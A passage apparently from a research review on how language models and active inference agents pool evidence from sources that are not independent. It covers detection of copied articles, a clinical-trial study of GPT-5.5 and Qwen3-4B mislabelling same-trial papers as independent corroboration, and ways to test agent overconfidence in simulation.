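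This remedy depends on finding the copies. A program that compared wording detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. A second program, which looked for names and quotations missing from the earlier article, detected 91% of the rewrites by one of those models, phi4. But it detected only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source as another article, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

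Even catching 92% of copies is too low a rate for a system that believes any claim with two apparently separate sources. If an attacker sends ten copies, the chance that the program misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and in a simulation this system accepted 57% of copied false claims. A builder who tests the system with only one copy would see it pass 92% of the time.

### Two publications from one clinical trial

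The Gemini result doesn't show whether a model that can recognise a shared source will use that knowledge without being told to. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical publications in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. A clinical trial often leads to several different papers, which may each contain new details but are based on the same patients.

In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the first piece of evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. The researchers used two tasks, each in a fresh conversation. In the recognition task, the model saw a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE, and had to say which was independent. In the pooling task, it received one of these reports as additional evidence, judged the claim, and marked whether the new report independently corroborated it.

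OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three such cases. But in the pooling task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each case. It handled exact repeats correctly, so the error was specific to different papers from the same trial. The smaller model Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern in two cases, and its pooling answers for the third were unusable.

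In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues gave the models study identifiers and told them to combine the evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four of five attempts to making it in none, and it still credited the independent trial. Qwen made the error in every attempt, even with the identifiers and the instruction.

The study is small, since repeating a question five times measures how stable the answer is but doesn't add new medical cases. It measured whether the model labelled a report as independent, so it doesn't show how much extra confidence the mistake produced. The two tasks also ran in separate conversations, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have pooled correctly after seeing its own answer to the recognition question.

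### What carries over to active inference agents

None of these experiments used active inference agents, so they are only indirect evidence of how well calibrated such agents are. The search task of Çatal and colleagues and the simulated classrooms of Yang and colleagues did not test calibration.

Bara's result for the independence rule carries over most directly to an active inference agent that gives each peer a separate channel, because the agent uses the same Gaussian formula. With the same prior, the same 32 reports and the same precision for each, the agent would calculate the same belief, so its intervals would also contain the truth only 26% of the time.

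The experiments in which language models did the pooling apply less well to agents with explicit precisions. Such an agent follows whatever rule its builder programmed, so it doesn't ignore a note about shared sources or treat it as a warning. In that respect it is like Opus and Sol in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and a bad rule would have its full effect on the pooled belief. A hybrid system, in which a language model sets the precision of each message, could both misuse the note and apply a bad rule.

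Active inference agents can also represent a dependence without using it properly. The factorised agent described earlier had the slipped gauge in its generative model but was still badly overconfident because of its approximation.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to test directly in simulation, where the builder knows the hidden state. The builder could keep one shared source, increase the number of peers from 1 to 32, and measure coverage and normalised squared error at each step. Each run should contribute one score, because an agent's errors at successive moments are related. Fifty runs per setting would usually be enough to detect overconfidence as large as that in the four-reader river example. Running the same reports through an exact joint belief and a factorised one would show whether the overconfidence comes from the agent's model or from its approximation.
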